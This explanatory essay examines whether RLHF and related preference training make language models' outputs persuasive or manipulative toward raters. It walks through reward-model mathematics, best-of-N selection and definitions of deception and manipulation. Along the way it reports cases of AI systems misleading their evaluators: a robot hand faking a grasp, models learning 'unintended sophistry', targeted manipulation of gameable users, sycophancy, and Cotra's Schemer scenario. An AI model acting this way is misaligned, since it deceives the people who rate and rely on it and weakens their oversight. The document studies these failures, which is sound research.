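# Are the Outputs That Human Raters Score Highest Optimised to Persuade or Manipulate Them?

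## How do human ratings shape what a model says?

A large language model writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. This initial training enables it to continue a text plausibly, but not necessarily to answer a question well, so developers train it further in a phase called post-training. For this they need some signal of which outputs are good, and a common one is people's opinion. Developers show outputs to raters, record which ones the raters prefer, and adjust the model to produce more like them. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

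The method appeals to developers because people can often recognise good work even when nobody can write down a rule for it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Non-experts compared pairs of short clips covering less than 1% of what the system did, and the system learned the tasks without access to the games' own scores. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated figure learned to backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took one person less than an hour. A scoring rule that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

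### One prompt, two outputs

Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, it can produce different outputs for the same prompt. Output A is "Yes, because 1900 is divisible by 4." Output B is "No, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400." B is correct. A rater reads both and picks the one they think is better. This choice is called a preference comparison.

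Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so the developer fits a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. To fit it, the developer needs a rule that connects scores with choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. In the form that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give it, the probability that a rater prefers B to A depends only on the difference between the two scores, r(B) and r(A):

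P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If the reward model scores output B at 2.0 and output A at 0.8, the difference is 1.2, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers B is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. Equal scores give 50%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, so if 77 raters in 100 preferred B, the difference settles near 1.2. The scores therefore reflect how often people prefer one output to another.

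In RLHF proper, the language model then writes outputs to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A reward model is reliable only for outputs of roughly the kind it has met, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximises

average score − (1/β) × drift

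where drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the optimisation pressure: a large β makes drift cheap and lets the score dominate. This problem has an exact solution. Each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(β × score), rescaled so that the total is one. With the scores above, the odds of B against A rise 3.3-fold at β = 1 and about 37-fold at β = 3. Practical algorithms only approximate this, and some developers drop the penalty altogether. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left it out by default because they did not see it improve their results.

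Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It works backwards from the exact solution. An output's score determines how far its probability moves, so the score can be calculated from that movement. It equals (1/β) × ln(new probability / old probability) plus a constant shared by all outputs to that prompt. The constant cancels when one output's score is subtracted from another's, so a developer can put the model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train directly on the raters' choices. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes data of this form for customers. Each example holds a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred, and the model learns to give the preferred kind a higher probability.

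Best-of-N sampling doesn't change the language model. The system draws N outputs to a prompt, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The scores make no difference when N = 1, but when N = 100 the user sees only the highest-scoring of a hundred outputs. N therefore controls how strongly the scores affect what the user sees, as β does in RLHF. How quality changes as either number grows is a separate mathematical question, but all three procedures push towards whatever the raters' choices favoured.

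### True quality, rating and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three quantities in this process. True quality, R*, is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. The human rating is what a particular person gives with limited time, knowledge and attention. The score used in training comes from a reward model or some other cheap substitute for the rater.

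In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. There were 34 tests on average, which people had written without time pressure. The raters were students of computer science or electronic engineering who had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own tests. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. There were too few human evaluations to fit a reward model, so the researchers imitated the raters by rewarding a program in training if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts.

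Ratings can differ from true quality because raters may lack the time or knowledge to find a fault, or may respond to something other than correctness. In the leap year example, if 60 raters in 100 remember only the divide-by-four rule and choose A, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score A about 0.4 above B. Training on that reward model will make the wrong answer more common even though it predicts the raters accurately, and more data of the same kind would not help.

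A reward model's scores can differ from raters' judgements because it learns from a limited sample of their choices and has to extrapolate to everything else. Some outputs will therefore score well even though no rater would approve them. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model that wrote barely readable summaries after being trained on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. They argue that such failures do less harm because a person who sees the output can reject it. An output that exploits the raters' own weaknesses gets past that check. Training is also less likely to produce such an output, because the model receives only the score and never the raters' reactions to its new outputs. It can therefore learn to mislead people only by exploiting a weakness that the reward model shares with the raters.

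For some prompts, the first gap hardly exists. When a user wants a birthday verse or a warmer tone, what people prefer is most of what the developer means by quality, and Google Cloud recommends preference tuning for subjective matters like these. Problems arise when raters can like an output that is wrong.

### Who the raters are

Paid annotators follow instructions, and a developer can train them, give them reference material and check their work. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". For their question-answering task, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people on the freelance marketplace Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and paid them $3 for each correct evaluation and $1.50 for each incorrect one. Paying by accuracy requires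 an answer key, which a developer collecting opinions on open-ended outputs usually does not have.

Users who press thumbs up or thumbs down are judging answers to their own questions. They usually rate a single output, without a second one to compare it with, and nobody has told them what to reward. They are well placed to judge whether an answer was useful to them, but often not whether it was true, since many people ask because they do not know. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes these ratings as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models to apply its written principles. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small share of its users before release and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so users' approval helps to select a finished model even if it played no part in training it.

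On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, a visitor types a prompt, reads outputs from two models and votes for the better one. Developers have a reason to care about these votes because they determine how the models rank. The votes also serve as training data. Wen and colleagues, for example, fitted one of their reward models to them.

### Ratings beside other training signals

Human ratings no longer dominate post-training as they do in early accounts of RLHF. In mathematics and programming, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which compares an answer with a known solution or runs the code, and rewards the model when it passes, without using a human rating. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) credits this approach with producing strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*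 (2026) points out that developers who use automatic checks must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length.

Other AI systems now do much of the judging where no automatic check exists. In one approach, a model supplies the preference labels instead of people, because human annotation is slow to scale. In another, an AI judge assesses an output against each item in a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the system combines the results into one reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for domains without checkable answers, and calls RLHF and DPO standard tools. Liu and colleagues write that in such domains feedback from humans or AI "remains the predominant training paradigm", but this claim doesn't separate human feedback from AI feedback.

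Human and AI ratings are hard to separate, because an AI judge may itself depend on human ratings. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for example, the judge scores each output separately against a generated rubric, and training rewards both the judge and the rubric generator for ranking pairs of outputs in the same order as people did. A taste that the raters share could therefore reach the final model even if no person rated that model's outputs.

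Large developers confirm that they still use human ratings but say little about how much. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data in the post-training set and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures. Google's public summary of Gemini's training data, from July (Google, 2026), also lists human-preference data. Anthropic says post-training aims to make its models behave in line with a written constitution, and it still pays workers to select preferences. Neither company's description of its training data gives proportions.

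OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how the signals combine. OpenAI used many rewards, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its written specification, and whether users liked them. An update to GPT‑4o in April 2025 added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and it withdrew the update within days. The share of training based on ratings is therefore a poor guide to their influence, which also depends on what behaviour the other rewards are preventing. Ratings matter most when answers are hard to check, which is also when raters have the least evidence to judge them by.

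### Where the worry came from

The concern that training on approval might reward appearances dates from the method's beginnings. OpenAI's 2017 post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched video from a single camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Training had found a behaviour that rated well but lacked true quality, in the sense used above, because the robot had not grasped the object. This required no intention to deceive. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth, which improved the ratings without changing the learning method.

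Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, extends the point to systems far more capable than their raters. She compares the developer to an eight-year-old who has inherited a company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials. A candidate who serves the child's interests will do well in these, but so will a "Sycophant", who does whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and a "Schemer", who behaves well until hired and then pursues his own agenda. Cotra argues that training on human evaluations has the same weakness because it selects for behaviour that earns approval, and people sometimes approve of bad behaviour that "superficially seems good". Her example is a financial adviser model that puts its clients into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. If the developer later discovers this and penalises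 it, the model may learn to serve its clients properly or to hide the losses better, and the developer may be unable to tell which.

Cotra also sets out the optimists' reply. They expect that rewarding honest answers where people can check them will tend to produce a model that also answers honestly where they cannot, because consistent honesty is simpler to learn. They add that models might be rewarded for exposing one another's faults, and that talk of saints and schemers is too anthropomorphic for systems that may have no long-term goals. The last objection has more force against the Schemer, which needs an agenda, than against the simpler worry about approval, which needs none, as the robot hand showed.

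## What would it mean for an output to be optimised to persuade or manipulate its rater?

In OpenAI's early experiment, human raters approved a grasp that a robot hand never made, although there was no plan to fool them. Some people who call a model's outputs "optimised to persuade" mean only that outputs can get undeserved approval in this way. Others mean that training has made the model better at passing off wrong answers as right, or that the model picks out people it can sway. These claims need different evidence, and evidence for the first may not support the others.

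### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim, overrating by selection, is that the highest-rated outputs are on average worse than their ratings suggest. This will happen whenever someone picks outputs by rating and the ratings contain some error unrelated to quality, even if the model has learned nothing about raters. The top outputs are usually there partly because they are good and partly because their raters were generous.

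To check the claim, a researcher can measure the true quality of the top-rated outputs independently, for example with an answer key or experts who have unlimited time. The measure must use the same scale as the ratings. Suppose raters estimate the probability that each of a thousand answers is correct. Their estimates average 55%, and 550 of the answers are correct, so overall the raters are neither too generous nor too harsh. For the hundred answers they rate highest, their estimates average 90%. If only 75 of those are correct, the raters have overrated the top group by 15 percentage points. If 90 are correct, they haven't overrated it, and the claim fails for these raters and these answers.

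Learned exploitation is a claim about what training does to a model. Some feature of an output, such as a confident tone, must raise raters' scores whether or not the answer is correct. The training reward must also favour that feature regardless of correctness, and the model must be able to learn to produce more of it. Raters will then approve a larger share of the model's wrong answers after training (a higher false positive rate).

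Simply comparing the rate before and after training can be misleading. Training may fix a model's obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones, which would raise the rate even if no wrong answer had become more convincing. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Practice at a task may also make a model's mistakes more plausible regardless of the reward, so the comparison needs a control model trained on correctness. The claim fails if the rate stays level, or if it rises just as much in the control model.

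The training must also be ordinary. Wen and colleagues call misleading behaviour that developers did not set out to produce "unintended sophistry". They distinguish it from behaviour in earlier experiments, where researchers told a model to deceive people or trained it on rewards designed to be gamed. Such experiments can show that a model is able to mislead, but they provide little evidence about whether training on ordinary human approval teaches it to.

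The strongest claim is targeted manipulation, in which the model changes its tactics according to signs that a particular person can be swayed. For this to happen, people must differ in what wins their approval, their messages must hint at the difference, and the model must have learned which tactic wins approval given those hints. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls users "gameable" if they "can be influenced to give positive feedback via harmful means", and tests the claim on simulated users, some gameable and some not.

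The test is to hold the request fixed and vary the signs of who is rating. If the model misleads people who seem gullible and deals honestly with everyone else, and did not do so before training, this supports the claim that its outputs are optimised to manipulate their rater. If it misleads everyone equally, it has learned to exploit raters without targeting particular ones. Adapting to the reader is not enough, since a good teacher also explains leap years differently to a child and to an astronomer. The model must vary its use of tactics that win approval for outputs that do not deserve it.

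Each claim can be true while the stronger ones are false. If raters' errors are random, the top-rated outputs will be overrated, but a model can't exploit the errors because no feature of an output reliably causes them. If all raters trust a confident tone, a model can exploit that trust without telling the raters apart.

### What the words mean

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's mind by communicating with them. It is not wrong in itself, since a correct answer with a good argument also persuades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as influence by honest and rational arguments, which leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs, and manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It acknowledges that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence.

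Deception traditionally requires a deceiver who intends to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Many researchers avoid this requirement for AI systems because there is no agreed way to identify intentions in them. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) instead adapts a definition from the study of animal signals. Under this definition, a system deceives a person when the person registers a signal from it, or fails to receive one it withheld, and responds in a way that benefits the system. The response must also be one that would be appropriate if the signal had its usual meaning, when in this case that meaning is false. For a model in training, "benefit" can mean a higher reward.

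The animal definition already required that the sender benefit, and the paper keeps this condition because it separates deception from error. The condition separates them less well for rated outputs than it seems to, because any mistake that a rater approves brings a reward. Read literally, the definition would make an honest mistake deceptive whenever a rater approved it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signalling, described in *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), offers a remedy by requiring that the misinformation be systematic and benefit the sender at the receiver's expense. A single approved mistake does not meet that standard, but a habit that training has strengthened because it earns approval may. The two definitions also differ over white lies, which *Alignment of Language Agents* counts as deceptive even when they help the listener, because its aim is to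 identify when a system's statements are untrue.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a person who should be corrected. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that the term, when applied to language models, first meant repeating a user's preferred answer and is now popularly defined as giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Agreement alone is not sycophantic, since users are often right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats alignment with the user as sycophantic once it begins to damage what the paper calls epistemic integrity. Sycophancy is narrower than persuasion because it goes along with a view the person already holds.

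A taste for a style is different from all of these. Some raters like short paragraphs or a warm tone, and a model that supplies them is giving people what they want. This is harmless as long as the style does not affect whether the rater thinks the answer is right. Researchers can test this by presenting the same answers, some correct and some wrong, in two styles and asking raters separately which version they like and which answers they believe. Warmth is only a matter of taste if it changes just what raters like, but it is a means of persuasion if it leads them to believe wrong answers they would have rejected in a cooler tone. The same rater can both like a feature and be persuaded by it.

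### Four criteria for manipulation, and a rival account

Manipulation is the hardest of these words to define. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out four criteria from which a definition might be built and describe the difficulties with each, but they do not settle on one definition.

The incentive criterion is met when influencing a person would raise the system's reward in training. Carroll and colleagues analyse this with causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. An incentive to change something exists if a path runs from the system's action, through that thing, to its reward. When users' thumbs-up ratings supply the reward, the output affects what the user thinks, which affects the rating. With a fixed reward model, no human rater is on the path during training, so the incentive is to produce whatever influenced earlier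 raters. In both cases, the incentive alone is little evidence that the system influences people. The system may not act on it because it has had too little training or never tries the behaviour that would raise its reward.

Intent is meant to pick out systems that reliably act on their incentives. A system has intent, in this sense, if people can understand it as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". Carroll and colleagues stress that they make no claim about the system's moral status, and that designers remain responsible for its safety. Researchers do not agree on how to measure intent, but a definition that left it out would count a system as a manipulator even if it had stumbled on a harmful tactic only once, while trying things at random.

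The third criterion, covertness, is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably requires it. A person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. It is less clear what the person has to be unaware of. Raters know that they are judging a machine's output, but few could say which of its features training has favoured. Asking raters whether they noticed any influence is unreliable, because the question itself may prompt them to say they did.

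Identifying harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about which changes in belief are harmful. With ratings, the person influenced and the person harmed may also be different. An annotator who approves a faulty program might lose a small bonus, while whoever later runs the program is harmed by its faults. A definition limited to harm to the person influenced would exclude most of what developers worry about.

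Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, rejects covertness as a criterion for manipulation. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh baking, and the buyers may know why. A company may make its subscription so tedious to cancel that customers give up, even though they know the tedium is deliberate. Both tactics seem manipulative, though neither is hidden. Conversely, much of what shapes our decisions goes unnoticed without anyone manipulating us.

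He also doubts that manipulation requires an intention to trick. His example is a website owner who uses software that shows visitors several designs and automatically adopts the one that sells the most. The winning design may contain a well-known manipulative technique, even though the owner wanted only an effective page and never chose the technique.

Klenk instead defines manipulation in terms of indifference: influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. A system without intentions can meet this condition, because "aim" can refer to the function that a means of influence serves. Klenk suggests comparing a system's actual output with the one it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference would be a sign of indifference.

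Klenk's account fits ratings rather well. A reward model that scores only approval gives the same credit whether a good reason or a confident tone won the approval, which is close to what Klenk means by indifference. The same feature makes the account hard to apply, since every output of such a system might count as manipulative, including the honest ones. Klenk concedes that the account could imply that generative AI is necessarily manipulative, and that it still needs a fuller statement of what revealing reasons involves.

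Philosophers are still far from agreeing on what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, also describes Robert Noggle's proposal that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice made against one's better judgement, and Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only a cluster of typical features. Noggle's account may be the easiest to use for deciding whether a particular rater has gone wrong, because the mistake can be identified with an answer key. However, the key does not show whether the output induced the mistake or the rater simply overlooked something.

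### Is selection enough?

These disagreements leave open what "optimised" means. Training may make persuasive outputs more common because they earn approval. Is that enough to call those outputs optimised to persuade, or must the model represent the rater and aim to persuade them?

A distinction from the philosophy of biology supports the view that selection suffices. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, separates selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. His example is a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. All the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, so the result is a selection of red marbles. But the toy selects for roundness, because a round marble would pass through whatever its colour.

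Selection for a trait thus depends on causes, and nobody has to intend it. Biologists say that farm pests were selected for resistance to the insecticide DDT, though no farmer wanted resistant pests. Jerry Fodor had argued that such claims require either a mind that chooses or general laws about which traits are fitter. Sober replied that facts about what causes survival and reproduction are enough, and that biology has general models of when selection will favour a trait.

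Suppose a model's answers become more confident during training. If raters reward only correctness, and correct answers tend to sound confident, the added confidence is a side effect. If raters also score wrong answers higher for sounding confident, training selects for confidence itself. If they give those higher scores because the tone makes them believe the answer, training selects for a form of persuasion. Developers can test whether tone affects ratings by writing the same answer in two tones and having raters score both, which is a more direct test than biologists can usually run on natural selection.

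Those who think optimisation to persuade requires more than selection can appeal to ordinary usage. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, observe that "sycophancy" has historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes an agent with motives. They add that studies of sycophancy in models do not measure whether people perceive the outputs as sycophantic. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that language models have no interests, no concept of advantage and no social goals, and proposes calling them complacent instead. On this view, saying that models set out to win people over mistakes a pattern in their outputs for a character trait.

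A better argument for requiring an aim is that having one affects what the model will do next. Selection can leave a model with a fixed habit, such as a confident tone, that stops working once raters have an answer key. A model that represents its raters and aims at their approval may switch to another tactic, perhaps one the key does not cover. The two models could behave identically throughout training and then require quite different precautions. Carroll and colleagues suggest telling them apart by changing how the system's behaviour affects a person and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

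Defenders of a looser vocabulary can answer the point about motives. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argues that people can identify such behaviour even if the systems do not strictly have beliefs or goals. It also notes that, according to functionalism in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and goals if it has suitably complex functional capabilities, whatever it is made of. But this does not answer the argument from prediction, because a model might deceive in the functional sense out of habit alone.

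Selection is enough for learned exploitation, which concerns a change in how often wrong answers win approval and what caused it. Selection does not show that a model has an aim. Targeted manipulation does not show this either, because a model could learn one habit for messages that sound dependent and another for messages that sound independent, without representing anyone's state of mind. Evidence of an aim would have to come from a new situation where the old tactic failed and the model found a replacement without further training.

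### Five answers about a leap year

Suppose again that a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year. One output correctly answers no, gives the rule about century years, and adds 200 words on the calendar reform of 1582. Raters prefer it to a single correct sentence. The output is not deceptive, because it gave nobody a false belief about 1900. If the user wanted the history, the higher rating reflects quality or a harmless taste. If raters skimmed the history and took its length as a sign of care, they overrated the output, even though it is correct. On Klenk's account, the extra text could still be manipulative if it was included because length scores well rather than because it helped anyone see why the answer is no.

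Another output reads, "Yes, 1900 was certainly a leap year, because it is divisible by four." A rater who approves it has made a mistake, but the model may only have repeated a common error in the confident tone of its training texts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that models may sound sure when they are wrong because authoritative language fools raters into approving incorrect outputs, but they offer this only as a possible explanation. To show that the answer was optimised to persuade, we would need evidence beyond the answer itself that training on approval made the model's wrong answers more confident, and that this confidence won over raters who would have rejected a hesitant version.

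If the output supports its wrong answer with a quotation from an almanac that does not exist, deception seems a more natural word. A quotation ordinarily signals that somebody wrote those words, so a rater who relies on it is misled about the source as well as the answer. But models also invent sources when nothing is at stake. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) distinguishes such hallucination from deception, which it describes as a misrepresentation that can cause some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. An invented quotation therefore fits the functional definition best if such inventions became more frequent because raters approved of them, though that would not be enough under a definition that requires intent.

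Whether flattery is sycophantic depends on what accompanies it. "Good question" before a correct answer is at worst a little cloying. But if a user wrongly says that 1900 was a leap year, an output that agrees and praises their knowledge of the calendar is sycophantic. If the praise is obvious, the criterion of covertness will miss it, though Klenk's criterion might not. The test for learned exploitation can also miss flattery. A user may give a thumbs up to an answer they know is wrong because the exchange was pleasant. This would not change the false positive rate, which records what raters believe to be correct.

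The last output gives the right answer and explains vividly that, with a leap year every four years without exception, the calendar would drift by about three days every four centuries, until the first day of spring fell in February. The image may persuade people who would have skipped over the bare rule. Cases like this are difficult for accounts that define manipulation as bypassing rational deliberation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about graphic but accurate warnings against smoking. *Alignment of Language Agents* accepts a definition broad enough to include such warnings, on the grounds that flagging too much is safer than flagging too little. For Klenk, the image is legitimate if it is there to show the user why the rule exists. A reward for vividness alone would equally favour the wrong answer, that 1900 was a leap year, if its explanation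 were as vivid.

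## Why would the highest-rated outputs be overrated?

The weakest of the three claims is that the highest-rated outputs are overrated because they were picked using ratings that contain errors. How much they are overrated depends on the errors and on the number of outputs to choose from.

### Picking the best of sixteen

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a question and a rater scores each one. Every rating is the sum of two parts:

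rating = true quality + error

Across answers, quality and error each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and they are independent of each other. Because the error averages zero, the rater is neither generous nor harsh overall.

The variances of the two parts add, so the ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-rated answer's rating averages 1.766 × 1.414, or about 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of this on average. The answer's true quality therefore averages about 1.25, which is well above the mean but only half its rating.

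Now suppose that the rater is less reliable and the error has a standard deviation of 2. Ratings are more spread out, and the winner's average rating rises to about 3.95. Quality supplies a smaller part of it:

share due to quality = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) = 1 / (1 + 4)

A fifth of 3.95 is 0.79, so the noisier rater gives the winner a higher rating but ends up with a worse answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove this rule for normally distributed quality and error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They interpret it as selection pressure being split between quality and error in proportion to their variances.

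As N grows, the top-rated answer becomes both better and more overrated. With the original rater, the top-rated of 1,000 answers has an average rating of 4.58 and a true quality of 2.29. Someone who only wants a good answer should still take the one with the highest rating.

A rater who knew how noisy their own impressions were could correct for this overrating. In the first case, halving every rating would make the winner's rating match its quality on average. But the answers would stay in the same order, so the user would see the same answer as before. That answer would still be worse on average than a perfect rater's choice from the 16, which would have an average quality of 1.77.

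### When wrong answers get the highest ratings

Unlike the error in that example, raters' real mistakes may depend on the answer they read. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, 25% are plainly wrong and get the lowest ratings, and 5% are wrong but so persuasive that raters score them above the correct ones.

Best-of-N sampling returns a persuasive error whenever at least one of the N answers is one. It returns a correct answer if none is a persuasive error and not all are plainly wrong, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.25^N.

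| N | Correct | Wrong but persuasive | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| 2 | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| 4 | 81% | 19% | under 1% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% | about 0% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% | about 0% |

Accuracy improves at first because selection removes the plainly wrong answers. By N = 4 hardly any of these remain, and each further draw is mainly another chance to find a persuasive error. A developer who tested only N = 1 and N = 2 would conclude that selecting by rating works well.

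The false positive rate also rises with N. If raters believe the persuasive errors and reject the plain ones, they accept 17% of the wrong answers they see at N = 1, 61% at N = 2 and 98% at N = 4. The model is the same in each case and writes a persuasive error one time in twenty.

RLHF applies the same pressure to the model's own probabilities. If plainly wrong answers score 0, correct ones 1 and persuasive errors 2, the exact solution weights each answer's original probability by exp(β × score). Accuracy rises from 70% to 75% at β = 1, then falls to 41% at β = 3 and 9% at β = 5. At β = 3, 59% of the model's answers are persuasive errors. If a feature such as a confident tone makes these errors persuasive, their increase is learned exploitation.

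### When does a trait become more common?

Shapira and colleagues work out the condition under which optimisation makes a trait of a model's outputs more common. They focus on agreement with a user's stated false belief, such as that 1900 was a leap year, but the mathematics applies to any trait.

Their results use covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. For the exact solution to RLHF, the change in how often the trait appears is

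change = covariance(trait, exp(β × score)) / average of exp(β × score)

where the trait counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's outputs to the prompt. For best-of-N sampling the change is

change = N × covariance(trait, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's outputs that score no higher than the output in question. At N = 16, an output at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely as before, and an output at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. A trait therefore spreads if it is overrepresented near the top of the range. In the example above, persuasive errors fill the top 5% of the range, and the formula reproduces the figures in the table.

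Neither formula includes the reason an output scored highly. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that optimisation can amplify a trait raters do not want when that trait merely accompanies quality.

Under light pressure, a trait's average level changes by roughly β × covariance(trait, score), so agreement with false beliefs becomes more common if agreeing outputs score higher on average than correcting ones. This difference in average scores is the reward gap.

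Average scores predict the effect of training less reliably under heavy pressure, because exp(β × score) gives most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose that agreeing outputs always score 1, while correcting outputs score 0 nine times out of ten and 2 the tenth time. Agreement scores 0.8 higher on average, and light pressure makes it more common. Once β passes about 2.2, the few excellent corrections carry so much weight that the model agrees less often than it did before training. Shapira and colleagues use a case like this to show that the effect can change direction as pressure increases. Heavy pressure can also make agreement more common when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing outputs have exceptionally high scores.

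### How the raters' bias enters the score

Optimisation can only amplify a reward gap that already exists in the reward model. The reward model learns this gap from comparisons between an output that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it.

Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias on a prompt as the average, over all the mixed pairs, of the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing output. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that raters choose that output and the probability that they don't. They are zero if raters are evenly split, about 0.41 if 60% choose agreement, and about −0.41 if 40% do. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, the reward gap equals this bias.

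Real choices will not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for some misfit:

reward gap ≥ bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the allowance for misfit is about 0.22. The gap is then guaranteed to be positive with a bias of 0.41, but not with a bias of 0.15.

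Counting how often agreement wins is not enough to find the bias. If nine in ten agreeing outputs beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, raters choose the agreeing output in 54% of comparisons. But the rare heavy defeats pull the average log-odds slightly below zero, and the reward model gives agreement the lower average score.

Raters may prefer an output that agrees with a mistake because they like its supportive tone, even if they know better. Earlier analysis of preference data suggests that raters have some preference for agreement. Or they may share the mistake. In that case, people who rate answers to their own questions, as users do, should produce a more sycophantic reward model than separate annotators would. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

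### How often do reward models favour agreement?

To measure the gap in existing reward models, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from datasets including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. They added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure. In others, the user disputed the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

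For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate and to correct the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user disputed a first answer. Since the corrective responses had the higher average score on most prompts, these results don't support the claim that preference-trained rewards favour agreement in general.

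Part of the measured gap may come from style. A response written to support somebody may also be warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some questions also had no false answer to correct, such as an example prompt in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The share could be higher or lower for the much larger reward models that commercial developers often use.

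The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how behaviour changes. They split the prompts into those with a positive gap and those with a negative gap, and ran best-of-N sampling on a separate language model. As N grew, the selected responses agreed with the user's mistake more often on the positive-gap prompts and less often on the negative-gap prompts. This supports the proposed mechanism better than a rise across all prompts would, because many things could make agreement more common overall.

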